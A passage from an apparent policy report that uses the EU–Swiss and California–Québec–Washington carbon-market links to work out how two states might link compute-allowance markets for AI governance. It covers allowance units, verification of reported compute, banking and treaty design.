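The rest of the treaty mostly covers administration. Each registry has to meet common security standards. One person starts a transfer and another approves it, and a delay of about a day gives an account holder time to stop a theft. Each side must tell the other at once if it suspects a security breach, and the link then closes. At first the registries exchanged messages on fixed dates, usually twice a month, but they now carry out transfers every working day. An airline with obligations in both systems deals with one authority and needs one account, although the two sets of obligations remain legally separate.

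Allowances that cross the border complicate national climate targets. If Swiss firms surrender 200,000 more EU allowances than EU firms surrender Swiss ones, Swiss emissions can exceed the Swiss cap by 200,000 tonnes. EU emissions are lower by the same amount, but Switzerland could appear to miss its target. Each side therefore reports every year how many of the other's allowances its firms hold and have surrendered. Both sides then account for the net flow under United Nations rules. For the last Kyoto period, the treaty provided for matching transfers of national quota.

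Governments may sell allowances only by auction, and they must admit firms from both systems on equal terms. The auction price should stay close to the market price. Switzerland and the EU still hold separate auctions, which ICAP attributes to legal limits on the EU's ability to sell Swiss allowances.

The treaty also has rules for sensitive information, most of which concerns registry security. The side that releases a document marks it as limited, sensitive or critical, according to the damage that disclosure or tampering would cause. If the two sides disagree, the higher marking applies. Information about firms' holdings and transactions is confidential, but public authorities can obtain it for purposes such as investigating fraud, money laundering or market manipulation.

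Each side can change its law but must notify the other while it is developing a relevant change. It sends a copy of the proposal and later of the adopted act, and either side can ask to discuss the proposal. If the change directly affects the essential criteria, the two sides have six months to agree on an amendment to the annex. If they fail, they must, within eight months of the original referral, examine every other way of keeping the agreement working.

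These discussions take place in a Joint Committee with representatives from both sides. The committee can amend the treaty's annexes but not its articles, and its decisions require both sides to agree, so Switzerland has the same veto as the EU. If the committee cannot settle a dispute within six months, either side can take it to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Neither side's courts have final authority over the treaty. Each side may negotiate a link with a third country but must inform the other, which decides whether to accept the new link or leave the treaty.

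### Prices and volumes

When the EU and Switzerland ratified the treaty, the Swiss market covered around 5 million tonnes a year and the EU's about 2 billion, roughly 400 times as much. Swiss prices had been erratic. According to factsheets from the Federal Office for the Environment, the auction price started at over CHF 40 in 2014, was down to CHF 7.15 in March 2019 and had recovered to CHF 18.15 by November 2019. EU prices, by contrast, rose from around €5 in 2013 to around €25 in December 2019.

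The price gap therefore reversed during the negotiations. In 2014 a Swiss firm would have gained from access to cheap EU allowances. By 2019 the link risked raising its costs, although the Swiss government still expected industry to pay less in the long run. Two states negotiating a compute link over several years could likewise see the expected winners and losers switch before the link opened.

Carbon Pulse's *Swiss carbon prices soar 150% in latest auction, as EU link draws* (2019) reported that Swiss auction prices rose 150% from March to November, just before ratification. A Swiss allowance bought that November would soon be usable in the EU, yet it cost only about €17 at the exchange rate then, a third less than an EU allowance. The discount probably reflected doubts about whether the link would open on time and how easily allowances could be transferred. Carbon Pulse also reported a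 Swiss warning that the first auction after linking could be cancelled if bids remained too low, but the sale went ahead in November 2020.

With daily transfers, the two prices should now be almost the same. The average EU auction price was €83.60 in 2023 and €64.74 in 2024. The European Commission publishes the number of allowances transferred each year (in thousands):

| Year | EU to Switzerland | Switzerland to EU | Net flow to Switzerland |
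|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 476 | 0 | 476 |
| 2021 | 1,051 | 1,524 | −472 |
| 2022 | 1,714 | 1,216 | 499 |
| 2023 | 2,604 | 1,837 | 766 |
| 2024 | 1,592 | 1,575 | 16 |
| Total | 7,437 | 6,152 | 1,285 |

Some allowances may have crossed the border more than once, but surrender figures count each one only once. In 2024, firms with accounts in the Swiss registry surrendered about 1.78 million EU allowances, 31 per cent of all allowances surrendered there. Firms with accounts in the EU registry surrendered 1.58 million Swiss allowances, 0.14 per cent of the total there.

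Airlines accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the EU allowances surrendered in the Swiss registry, but not all of those allowances covered Swiss obligations. Each airline settles its obligations under both systems with a single authority, either in Switzerland or in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Technical information Accompanying the document Report from the Commission* (2025), the airlines that Switzerland administers emitted 0.93 million tonnes under the Swiss system in 2024 and 1.06 million under the EU's. They surrendered 1.58 million EU allowances, so at least 0.52 million of these went towards their Swiss obligations, covering 56 per cent of them. EU allowances made up only 5 per cent of what industrial plants in Switzerland surrendered. Most of the Swiss-administered airlines also fly within the EU and hold EU allowances anyway, so they can use the link without looking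 for a trading partner. Cloud companies with data centres in two linked states would be in the same position.

### A draft for compute

Two states with compute allowance systems could use the Swiss treaty as a template. The draft below is inferred from the treaty's text and assumes that both states already cap the same thing.

| Clause | Draft for states A and B | Change from the Swiss treaty |
|---|---|---|
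| Recognition | Each regulator shall accept for surrender any compute allowance valid for surrender in the other system. | The unit |
| Essential criteria | Each system shall be mandatory, have an absolute cap and meet the standards in Annex I. | Most of the annex |
| Registries | A secure connection shall carry allowances between the registries. Each allowance shall show which state issued it. | Almost none |
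| Net flows | Each state shall report yearly how many of the other's allowances its firms hold and have surrendered. | None, unless a treaty also sets national ceilings |
| Auctions | Each state shall admit firms from both systems on equal terms, within a joint limit on holdings. | The limit on holdings |
| Sensitive information | Each state shall protect what it receives and shall supply the evidence listed in Annex II. | The duty to supply evidence |
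| Notice | Each state shall notify the other of any draft law that may affect the criteria. | Shorter deadlines |
| Joint Committee | Representatives of both states shall run the agreement and amend its annexes by consent. | None |
| Disputes | Either state may take an unresolved dispute to arbitration. | Arbitrators with access to secret evidence |
| Third parties | Each state shall inform the other before linking with a third, and the other may refuse to continue. | None |

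The registry clause is the easiest to reuse, because registry software can track permits the same way whether they cover tonnes or FLOPs. The committee also needs little change. The third-party clause could matter more than it does for carbon. If B linked with C, firms in B could surrender C's allowances at home and sell their own to A. C's cap would then affect A even if A refused every allowance marked with C's code.

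The notice procedure also works for compute, but its deadlines suit a cap that changes by a few per cent a year. At Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year, a cap doubles in the six months the committee has under the Swiss treaty to agree on an amendment. It grows sixteenfold in two years, which is roughly how long the partners took to update Annex I. A compute treaty would need deadlines of weeks, or an annex that set the caps several years ahead.

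The essential criteria need the most new drafting. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme sets no total, so it would fail the EU's requirement for an absolute cap. Christoph's scheme uses risk multipliers, so the criteria would have to set standards for the evaluators, as the Swiss treaty does for the firms that verify emissions. Under Plan A, the criteria would have to specify which chips and factories count.

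Exemptions that hardly matter for carbon could undermine a compute link. The EU–Swiss treaty exempts military, customs and police flights, search and rescue flights, and flights carrying monarchs and ministers on official business. If a compute agreement copied the military exemption, it would exclude the computation that a rival state might fear most. Without that exemption, each government would have to count its armed forces' computing and show the other the result.

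Under the Swiss treaty, each side relies on the other's verifiers and has no right to inspect the other's factories. The annex sets the verifiers' standards, and the preamble refers to the "close connections and the special relationship" between the parties. States that see each other as competitors in AI would presumably want more proof, such as records of where large clusters of chips are and what they have run, or safety evaluators' findings.

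The information exchanged in a compute link would be more sensitive than a cement works' emissions. An evaluator's report on how someone could misuse a model is also a guide to misusing it. Even an account balance can reveal a developer's plans, by showing that it has bought enough allowances for a very large training run. The Swiss confidentiality rules cover how the recipient handles a document and keep registry data from outsiders. In a compute link, a state might want to keep the data from the partner government itself. The treaty would have to list the evidence that each side must give the other, and perhaps let inspectors accepted by both confirm a total without passing on the details behind it.

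Cloud companies would find it convenient to deal with a single authority, as airlines do, but this arrangement depends on trust. State A's regulator would collect reports and enforce obligations under State B's law against a company that A's government might regard as a national asset. The Swiss treaty addresses a milder form of this problem by having each side enforce its own rules when the authority in charge of an airline cannot do so alone. A compute treaty could keep that rule and give B's regulator the right to see the company's records.

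### A partner four hundred times larger

The European Commission argues that compatibility is "not a matter of size but of qualitative requirements". It cites a comparison in its *Technical information*, in which Swiss plants emitted 3.7 million tonnes in 2024 and EU plants 1,033 million. This is a fair description of the treaty, since the recognition clause would read the same for two equal partners, but size does determine how much harm a mistake does.

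Switzerland adjusted its cap late, but the extra 100,000 allowances could not noticeably change the price in a market of more than a billion. A delay would matter more between partners of equal size. Suppose states A and B each cap compute at 100 units, let their caps quadruple every year, and then agree to slow the growth to a doubling. A does so on time and B is a year late. A issues 200 allowances and B issues 400, so the joint supply for that year is 600, 50% more than the 400 the two governments intended. Partners of equal size would therefore need to check each other's laws and update the criteria before every new period, not afterwards.

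In Doda and Taschini's formula, each country's shocks affect the linked price in proportion to its size. With emissions as a rough measure of size, only about 1/400 of a shock to Swiss demand reaches the common price. The EU therefore took on almost no price risk by linking, while Switzerland in effect adopted the EU's price. Two compute markets of equal size could each expect to be more exposed to the other's shocks than the EU is to Switzerland's.

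The difference in size also determined whose rules the partners started from. Switzerland brought in aviation on the EU's terms and matched the EU's rate of reduction, and in return its 50 or so plants gained access to a market with about 11,000. Although Switzerland has a formal veto in the Joint Committee, rules have mostly passed from the EU to Switzerland. Two states of similar size would have the same committee but no obvious template, and each could insist on its own version of the essential criteria.

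The link has also not had to cope with a large, lasting shift of the regulated activity. In 2024, allowances equal to nearly a third of the Swiss system moved in each direction, but the two flows almost cancelled out. Firms on both sides together surrendered about 5.47 million Swiss allowances, against emissions of about 5.36 million tonnes under the Swiss system, a difference of 2 per cent. In the earlier example of two compute markets, 15 of state B's 40 allowances moved to A, and the computation moved with them. The Swiss clause on net flows would record such a shift accurately, but the treaty would not limit it.

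## Making an allowance mean the same in both states

The EU and Switzerland could accept each other's allowances because they already agreed on what a tonne of emissions was. Two states with compute markets would first have to agree on a unit, and the obvious one, the FLOP, is much easier to define than to measure.

Carbon regulators start from a physical quantity, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same in Zurich as in Frankfurt. Governments use a common table to convert other gases into it. In the EU's market, a chemical plant that releases a tonne of nitrous oxide surrenders 265 allowances, because over 100 years the gas traps about 265 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The 100-year period is a convention, and methane would count for about three times as much if the period were 20 years. An arbitrary period still works for two partners if both use the same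 one.

Under the monitoring rules, a power station then calculates its emissions in tonnes by multiplying the fuel it has burned by the fuel's carbon content. EU rules generally require the largest plants to know the quantity burned to within 1.5 per cent. An independent verifier accredited by a national body checks the result against evidence such as fuel invoices, which help because the supplier has no stake in the plant's emissions.

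### Four units for a compute allowance

An allowance could permit a set number of FLOPs, whatever chip performs them, but regulators have no equivalent of the fuel invoices used to check emissions in a carbon market. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them.

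A second unit is the chip-hour, the use of one chip of a stated model for an hour. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. But a newer chip does more work in an hour, so the regulator needs a table to convert between models. Chip-hours also include time when a chip is idle, waiting for data.

Installed capacity, which Plan A would cap, is the easiest unit to inspect because inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. This measures speed, whereas an allowance in FLOPs measures the total amount of work. One H100 running at full speed for a year could perform about 3 × 10^22 operations, but it would perform fewer if it were idle for part of that time. To exchange capacity permits for FLOP permits, two states would therefore have to assume how heavily companies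 use their chips and for how many years.

The last candidate, Christoph's risk-weighted FLOPs, comes closest to what a safety regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to equalise. The allowances would be equal only if evaluators in both states gave the same training run the same multiplier, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages.

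### One training run, several bills

Even without risk weights, two reasonable ways of counting can produce very different bills. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOPs, the level at which their draft treaty requires monitoring. The number of operations depends on the number of chips $N$, each chip's peak speed $R$, the time $t$ and the utilisation $u$, which is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice:

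$$\text{FLOPs} = N \times R \times u \times t$$

Scher and colleagues' figure assumes 50 per cent utilisation and the FP8 format, conditions they call "realistic but optimistic". FP8 uses 8 bits per number and lets an H100 work about twice as fast as it does with FP16. With $R$ at 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, the 16 chips need about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Suppose one allowance covers 10^20 FLOPs, so this run needs 100 allowances. State A counts operations, while State B counts chip time and uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions to match its allowance to A's. The run takes about 2,807 chip-hours, so B sets one allowance at 28 chip-hours.

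Now suppose a developer does the same run at 40 per cent utilisation because its chips spend more time waiting for data. The run takes 9.1 days and about 3,509 chip-hours. The developer owes 100 allowances in A, which counts the same 10^22 operations as before, but 125 in B.

The table shows the number of allowances owed for 10^22 operations under these two methods, and under a third in which the regulator weights each operation by the number of bits it uses.

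| Format and utilisation | Operations (A) | Chip time (B) | Operations weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 60% | 100 | 83 | 50 |
| FP8, 50% | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| FP8, 40% | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| FP16, 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| FP16, 40% | 100 | 250 | 100 |

Precision makes a larger difference than utilisation. A developer that moves from FP16 to FP8 needs half as many allowances under the second and third methods, but the same number under the first. Scher and colleagues' draft counts either the actual operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so using a shorter format doesn't reduce the allowances a developer needs, while using a longer one increases them. Two linked states could adopt this rule, but both would have to do so.

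The two states could not use an exchange rate to fix the mismatch between operations and chip time. One tonne of nitrous oxide always counts as 265 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the ratio between the allowances a run needs in A and in B changes from run to run. At a rate of one to one, efficient developers would compute in B and inefficient ones in A. Suppose a company in B with 60 per cent utilisation buys 100 allowances from A. They would have covered 10^22 FLOPs in A, but they cover 1.2 × 10^22 in B. The same allowances now permit a fifth more computation, which breaks the premise that linking leaves the caps unchanged.

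### Counting training but not inference

Scher and colleagues' limits apply only to training, but the boundary between training and inference is not sharp. Their definition of training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it based on how well it did. The attempts are a form of inference. If a developer uses 3 × 10^22 FLOPs on attempts and 10^22 on adjustments, a state that counts both requires 400 allowances, while a state that counts only the adjustments requires 100.

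Linking creates another problem if one state, B, caps both training and inference while its partner, A, caps only training. Suppose a company in B uses 100 allowances a year to answer its customers' questions. It moves this work to a data centre in A, where it needs no allowances, and sells its 100 to a developer in A, who uses them to train with another 10^22 FLOPs. Training has increased, but inference has not fallen. Without the link, the company could still have moved its work, but it could have sold the allowances only to other firms in B. Carbon treaties prevent this by including the industries covered among their essential criteria, and a compute treaty would need to list the activities covered in the same way.

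Inspectors may be able to tell training from inference without reading a company's code. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. Text answers can pass through the slow connection, but the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together are too large. This method would require physical access to the data centre and minor changes to existing equipment.

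### Banking while algorithms improve

Even if A and B counted identically, what a developer could do with an allowance would change over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company that banked an allowance for two years could use it to train a model that would have required nine allowances when the government issued it.

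After two years, a newly issued allowance supports as much capability as a saved one, so a constant cap permits nine times as much capability whether or not firms bank. Banking does the most damage when a government tries to offset this by tightening the cap. To keep capability constant, it would have to cut a cap of 100 allowances to about 33 in the second year and 11 in the third. If firms had saved 10 allowances from the first year, using them in the third would nearly double that year's supply. Under a carbon cap that fell by 4.3 per cent a year, the same saving would add about 11 per cent.

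Nobody knows the rate precisely enough to write it into a treaty without argument. Scher and colleagues take theirs from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. An allowance banked for two years would be worth about 28 of the original ones at the fast end of that range and about 3 at the slow end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and different co-authors, compared models by their benchmark scores and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier work.

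*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on a single rate of algorithmic progress. It attributes most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and small models improved much more slowly. If that pattern continues, a fair adjustment for a large developer's banked allowances would be too harsh for a small developer's.

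Now suppose that A lets firms bank unused allowances for later years, while B makes them expire. After a slow year, firms in B have 5 allowances they do not need. These would expire without a link, but linking lets the firms sell them to companies in A, which bank them. B's rule then no longer removes any allowances from the market.

B would gain little by refusing allowances issued in earlier years. A company in A with 15 old allowances and 15 new ones would surrender the old ones at home and sell the new ones to B. As long as A's firms have enough obligations of their own to use up the old allowances, the more permissive banking rule would in practice apply to both states.

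The partners could ban banking, or make banked allowances lose value each year. The rate of loss would have to be the same in both states. If A cut the value of banked allowances to a third every year and B to a half, an allowance would keep a ninth of its value after two years in A and a quarter in B, so companies would bank their allowances in B. A complete ban is simpler and does not depend on an estimate of progress, but it would remove a cushion against price swings and stop a small developer from saving up for a large run.

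### What one state can check about another

Even if negotiators agreed on all these rules, each state would still have to trust the other's reported figures. How far it can check those figures depends on the unit in which allowances are measured.

Evidence on FLOPs is the weakest. An H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them a poor defence against cheating, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Each circuit would deduct from a licensed quota as the chip works, but no functional prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have such meters, so a programme that began in 2027 would finish between about 2032 and 2035. Scher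 and Thiergart are more hopeful about fitting a secure processor alongside existing chips, and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Chip time is easier to check. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now, although they leave out companies that run their own chips and do not add up a customer's use across providers. For agreements between states, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The rerun must happen in a data centre that both states trust to keep the code secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy with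 cooperative operators, but Ansari finds no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work.

Compute accounting works better for enforcing a treaty ceiling than for running a market. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOPs would take about 280,000 H100-hours, so inspectors could ignore a gap of 10,000 hours in the register. In state B's market, that gap is about 356 allowances that somebody should have surrendered. A market can tolerate small errors, as carbon markets do, but they have to be small for every firm because each error is worth money.

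Installed capacity is the most promising unit for states that distrust each other, at least for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the special memory they need. Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but located only 15 per cent of the total in specific facilities. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a determined government would do better. Even so, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

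Hidden computation does more harm in a linked market than in two separate ones. In the earlier example, firms in B cut their use from 40 units to 25 and sold 15 allowances to A for 750. If they only pretended to cut, they would still receive the 750, and the two states together would use 115 units of computation under a joint cap of 100. B's government would have little reason to look for the 15 hidden units, since its own firms profit from them.

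The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is fairly optimistic about verification in cooperative settings, where it considers the amount of compute and its split between training and inference verifiable now or soon. Between rivals, it says, chips and software would first need better protection against tampering. Experts disagree widely on whether hardware could provide the verification. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it impossible. The brief also warns that basic facts such as the location or capacity of data centres can reveal strategic information.

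Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new hardware. But they assume strong political will, and a government might allow this to avert a catastrophe but refuse it for the modest savings from linking markets.

### Training runs spread over several sites

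A steelworks emits from one place, but a developer can divide a training run among data centres in different cities or countries, which Scher and Thiergart regard as a serious problem for verification. They think several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small facilities. At the speed in the earlier example, ten sites with 5,000 H100s each would reach 10^26 FLOPs in about 23 days, if dividing the work did not slow it down. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with a capacity of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Each of the ten sites would be half that size. Ansari adds that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when several providers share the work.

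Splitting a run between the two states also lets a developer exploit exemptions. Suppose A and B both exempt training runs below 10^22 FLOPs. A developer that performs 0.8 × 10^22 FLOPs in each state has completed a run of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, but neither regulator asks for allowances unless the two compare records. A linked market would therefore need joint registers of both training runs and allowances.

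The partners would also have to decide which state collects the allowances. The EU and Switzerland assign each flight to the place it departs from, but a training run has no starting point of that kind. If A required allowances for computation on its territory and B required them for computation by its companies, a developer from B that trained in A would owe allowances to both states, while a developer from A that trained in B would owe none. A rule based on chip location is easier to enforce because the regulator can inspect the chips. It also lets a state know what happens on its territory, though not what its companies do elsewhere.

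### Compute futures as a test of a standard unit

Linked allowances need to be interchangeable. Futures contracts, which fix a price today for something a buyer will need later, also need interchangeable units so that traders can exchange them easily. Exchanges announced several compute futures in 2026, and most define the unit as time on a particular model of chip.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one contract for the H100 and another for its successor, the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, roughly a month's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The contracts fix the amount of time, but the work a company gets out of it varies. A month on an H100 would use about 26 of the allowances in the earlier example at 50 per cent utilisation, but about 21 at 40 per cent.

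CME's competitors also separate chips by model. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), another large American exchange group, plans contracts for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX 5090, according to Structured Retail Products' *ICE and Ornn plan GPU compute futures launch*. Compute Desk (2026) announced on 3 December that futures based on its price indexes had begun trading on an EU-regulated venue, with separate indexes for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Even two contracts for the same chip may not match, because Compute Desk tracks bulk capacity that customers reserve in advance, while ICE's first contracts would follow spot prices for immediate use.

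ICE has also planned a contract with a common unit. Bulusu (2026) reported in July, in *ICE to launch futures on NATIVX compute price index*, that the contract would follow an index called COIL. ICE describes COIL as "energy-normalized", with compute and connectivity converted into "one stable unit". This is closer to Bornstein and Bedi's idea of allowances in megawatts than to a count of FLOPs. So the industry has at least two competing ideas of what to trade.

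American regulators have doubts about all of them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for public comments in August, and Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) lists limited standardisation and uncertainty over what the underlying commodity should be among the CFTC's concerns. CME had hoped to open trading on 5 October but, according to The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, could not get approval by then. Basar (2026), in *CME on Track for Record Year*, reported that CME's chief executive still hoped for a decision later that month.

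Rental prices suggest that different chips are partly interchangeable. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, a column on CME's plans, gives hourly rents of $5.86 for a B200 and $2.77 for an H100, a ratio of 2.1. Nvidia's specifications put the B200's FP16 speed at about 2.3 times the H100's, so customers seem to pay roughly in proportion to the operations they get. But one pair of prices is thin evidence, and the column argues that an hour on one chip does not replace an hour on the other. It compares compute to internet bandwidth, which traders tried to turn into a commodity in 1999. Quality and reliability varied too much for them to agree on a standard, and the market collapsed along with Enron, its main backer.

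Unlike those traders, regulators can impose a conversion rate that buyers would not accept in a private contract. A company that needs a B200 will not take 2.3 H100s if its software runs badly on them, but it can surrender 2.3 allowances to use the B200. A and B could therefore adopt a table of chip-hour weights, one for each model, before any exchange settles on a common unit. They would have to agree on a new weight every time a manufacturer released a chip, and each government would want a low weight for the chips its own companies used.

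## Matching rules in California, Québec and Washington

Two governments that have agreed on a unit still have to make their auctions, deadlines and price limits fit together. The EU and Switzerland arranged this by treaty. California and Québec could not, because the American constitution forbids states to make treaties. Instead, they wrote separate but largely matching regulations, under which each government accepts the other's allowances. The link opened on 1 January 2014, and Washington State is now preparing to join it.

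### Parallel regulations and a promise to consult

Papy (2024) traces the common design of the California and Québec markets to February 2007, when the governors of Arizona, California, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington founded the Western Climate Initiative. Four Canadian provinces had joined by 2008, and the members planned to open a shared market in January 2012. Several members had withdrawn by then, but California and Québec kept the shared design and opened their markets in 2012 and 2013.

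The agreement between California and Québec has little legal force. The current version, the *Agreement on the Harmonization and Integration of Cap-and-Trade Programs* (California Air Resources Board, 2017), dates from Ontario's brief membership. Each party recognises the others' allowances only as its own regulations provide, and the agreement doesn't change existing law or require any party to pass new law. If Québec deleted the clause in its regulations that accepts California's allowances, the agreement would not oblige its regulator to keep accepting them. By contrast, the treaty linking the EU and Swiss markets itself requires each side to accept the other's allowances.

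The parties do promise to discuss proposed changes to their rules, decide together which differences matter, and refer problems to a committee with one member from each government. The committee can only recommend changes, whereas the EU–Swiss Joint Committee can amend the annexes of its treaty. The new agreement with Washington is no stricter. DLA Piper's *Québec, California, and Washington State announce climate agreement* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary, with no rights enforceable in court.

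This approach could suit a national government that finds treaties hard to ratify. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but a regulator with authority from Congress could accept foreign compute allowances by issuing a rule.

### One auction, one registry, two currencies

In practice, California and Québec have merged their markets more fully than the EU and Switzerland have. They auction allowances together four times a year and had held 23 joint auctions by May 2020, according to the legal study *Enforcement and Withdrawal*. Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cap-and-Invest Linkage Criteria* (2026) explains that each government decides how many allowances to offer, all buyers pay the same price, and the governments split the proceeds in proportion to the allowances each sold. If states A and B in the earlier example auctioned their 100 compute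 allowances together, the price would settle at 50. A would receive 3,000 for its 60 allowances and B 2,000 for its 40. The auction would also create a visible price, which a market with only a few companies might otherwise lack.

California and Québec also share a single registry, while the EU and Switzerland have two that exchange messages. Only regulators can see an allowance's serial number, so a firm does not know which government issued the allowances it holds. A buyer who doubts that Québec will stay in the link can't demand a discount on Québec's allowances. This keeps the price uniform but removes a possible warning. In a compute market, a discount on one state's allowances might be the earliest sign that traders no longer trust its enforcement.

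WCI, Inc., a non-profit company incorporated in 2011, provides technical support for the registry and the auctions. Rival states might struggle to find a company that both would trust with a list of who was buying enough compute allowances for a very large training run.

Bidders can pay in American or Canadian dollars. Each government sets a floor price in its own currency, and the higher floor after conversion applies to everyone. Suppose California's floor is US$26 and Québec's is C$34 (invented figures). When one American dollar buys C$1.40, Québec's floor is worth US$24.29, so California's floor applies. If the Canadian dollar strengthens to 1.25 per American dollar, Québec's floor is worth US$27.20, and a refinery in Los Angeles has to pay at least that much, solely because the exchange rate changed.

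### Prices and flows

Washington's separate market has been much more expensive than the joint one. The figures below are auction prices in US dollars.

| Auction in 2025 | California–Québec | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29.27 | 50.00 |
| Second | 25.87 | 58.51 |
| Third | 28.76 | 64.30 |
| Fourth | 28.32 | 70.86 |
| Average | 28.06 | 60.92 |

The joint market's second auction cleared at $25.87, that year's price floor. By August 2026 the price had risen to $32.48. A Jones Day analysis published by Mondaq (2026) suggests that buyers were anticipating tighter caps and more certain rules.

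Allowances have flowed mainly from California to Québec. Québec gets almost all of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, so it has few cheap emissions cuts left, and its firms have tended to buy Californian allowances instead. Critics in Québec object that money leaves the province and that Québec meets part of its target with cuts made elsewhere. Defenders answer that avoiding a tonne of emissions in California helps the climate as much as avoiding one in Québec.

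The defence works only if the imported allowance was scarce. A Californian firm that sells an allowance it needed has to cut its own emissions by a tonne, but if it would never have used the allowance, Québec emits an extra tonne and nobody emits less. The Department of Ecology says the joint market has had more than enough ordinary allowances, so part of the flow may have come from this surplus. However, firms can bank surplus allowances, so some of these sales probably brought forward emissions that would have happened later.

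Like the EU and Switzerland, the partners adjust for the net flow of allowances so that they do not both claim the same emission cut. They adopted their method in 2022, eight years after the link opened. Firms can also earn offset credits by paying for emission cuts outside the capped industries. The method assigns these credits to the place that issued them, regardless of where a firm surrenders them.

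### California's findings and the federal lawsuit

Section 12894 of California's Government Code, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids state agencies to accept another government's allowances until the governor has made four findings. That government's requirements must be at least as strict as California's. California must be able to enforce its own law, including against firms in the other government's territory, as far as the federal and state constitutions allow. The link must provide for equally strict enforcement, and it must not expose California to significant liability. The governor considers the attorney general's advice and has 45 days to decide, and no court may review the decision.

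The section does not require new findings if a partner later weakens its rules. That gap would matter more for compute, because a state could double the value of its allowances within months by changing how it counts training.

In October 2019 the federal government challenged California's link with Québec in *United States v. California*. It argued that the agreement was a treaty, which no state may make, or at least a compact with a foreign power, which requires the consent of Congress. It also argued that the link interfered with foreign commerce and with the president's control of foreign policy, while President Trump was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement.

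A federal judge in Sacramento rejected the treaty and compact arguments in March 2020. The agreement's weakness helped California, because each party could still change its own regulations or leave, as Ontario had done. In July the judge also rejected the foreign-policy argument, because the federal government had not shown that the link conflicted with a clear federal policy or had more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs. The government did not pursue the commerce claim to judgment. It appealed the rulings but dropped the appeal in 2021 under President Biden, so no higher court has ruled on these arguments.

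The risk remains. An executive order of April 2025 criticised California's carbon market and directed the attorney general to act against state climate laws. According to Argus' *Wash., WCI lay out carbon market linkage plan* (2026), the draft agreement with Washington includes a clause that would preserve the link between the other partners if a court barred one of them from taking part.

National governments that linked compute markets would not face the constitutional limits that apply to American states. But if California set up a compute market and linked it to a foreign one, the foreign-policy argument against the link would probably be stronger than it was for carbon, since the federal government already controls exports of AI chips for national security. Under the ruling, a loose agreement is easier to defend in court, but a state that relies on its partner's cap for safety would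 want a binding one.

### Washington's accession

Washington State helped found the Western Climate Initiative but did not pass a carbon market law until 2021. It opened its market in 2023, with rules intended to be compatible with California's. California, Québec and Washington signed a new agreement on 25 June 2026. According to Carbon Quarterly's *Linking Up*, the agreement takes effect only when each government has completed its own legal steps and all three have agreed on a date.

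Washington's cap for 2026 is 49.0 million allowances, about the same as Québec's and less than a fifth of California's 254 million. Cullenward (2026), a climate economist, put prices at about $55 in Washington and $30 in California and expects them to meet in between. He thinks California's problems will affect Washington much more than Washington's solutions will affect California. Weighting the two prices by the caps gives a joint price of about $33. On this rough estimate, Washington would earn about 40 per cent less from each allowance it auctions, while the price in California and Québec would rise by about 12 per cent.

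Some of the price gap may have closed already. Argus reported a price above $74 for Washington's allowances in March 2026. Traders who expect to use Californian allowances in Washington soon have less reason to pay that much. Swiss prices also moved in anticipation of a link, rising before the one with the EU opened.

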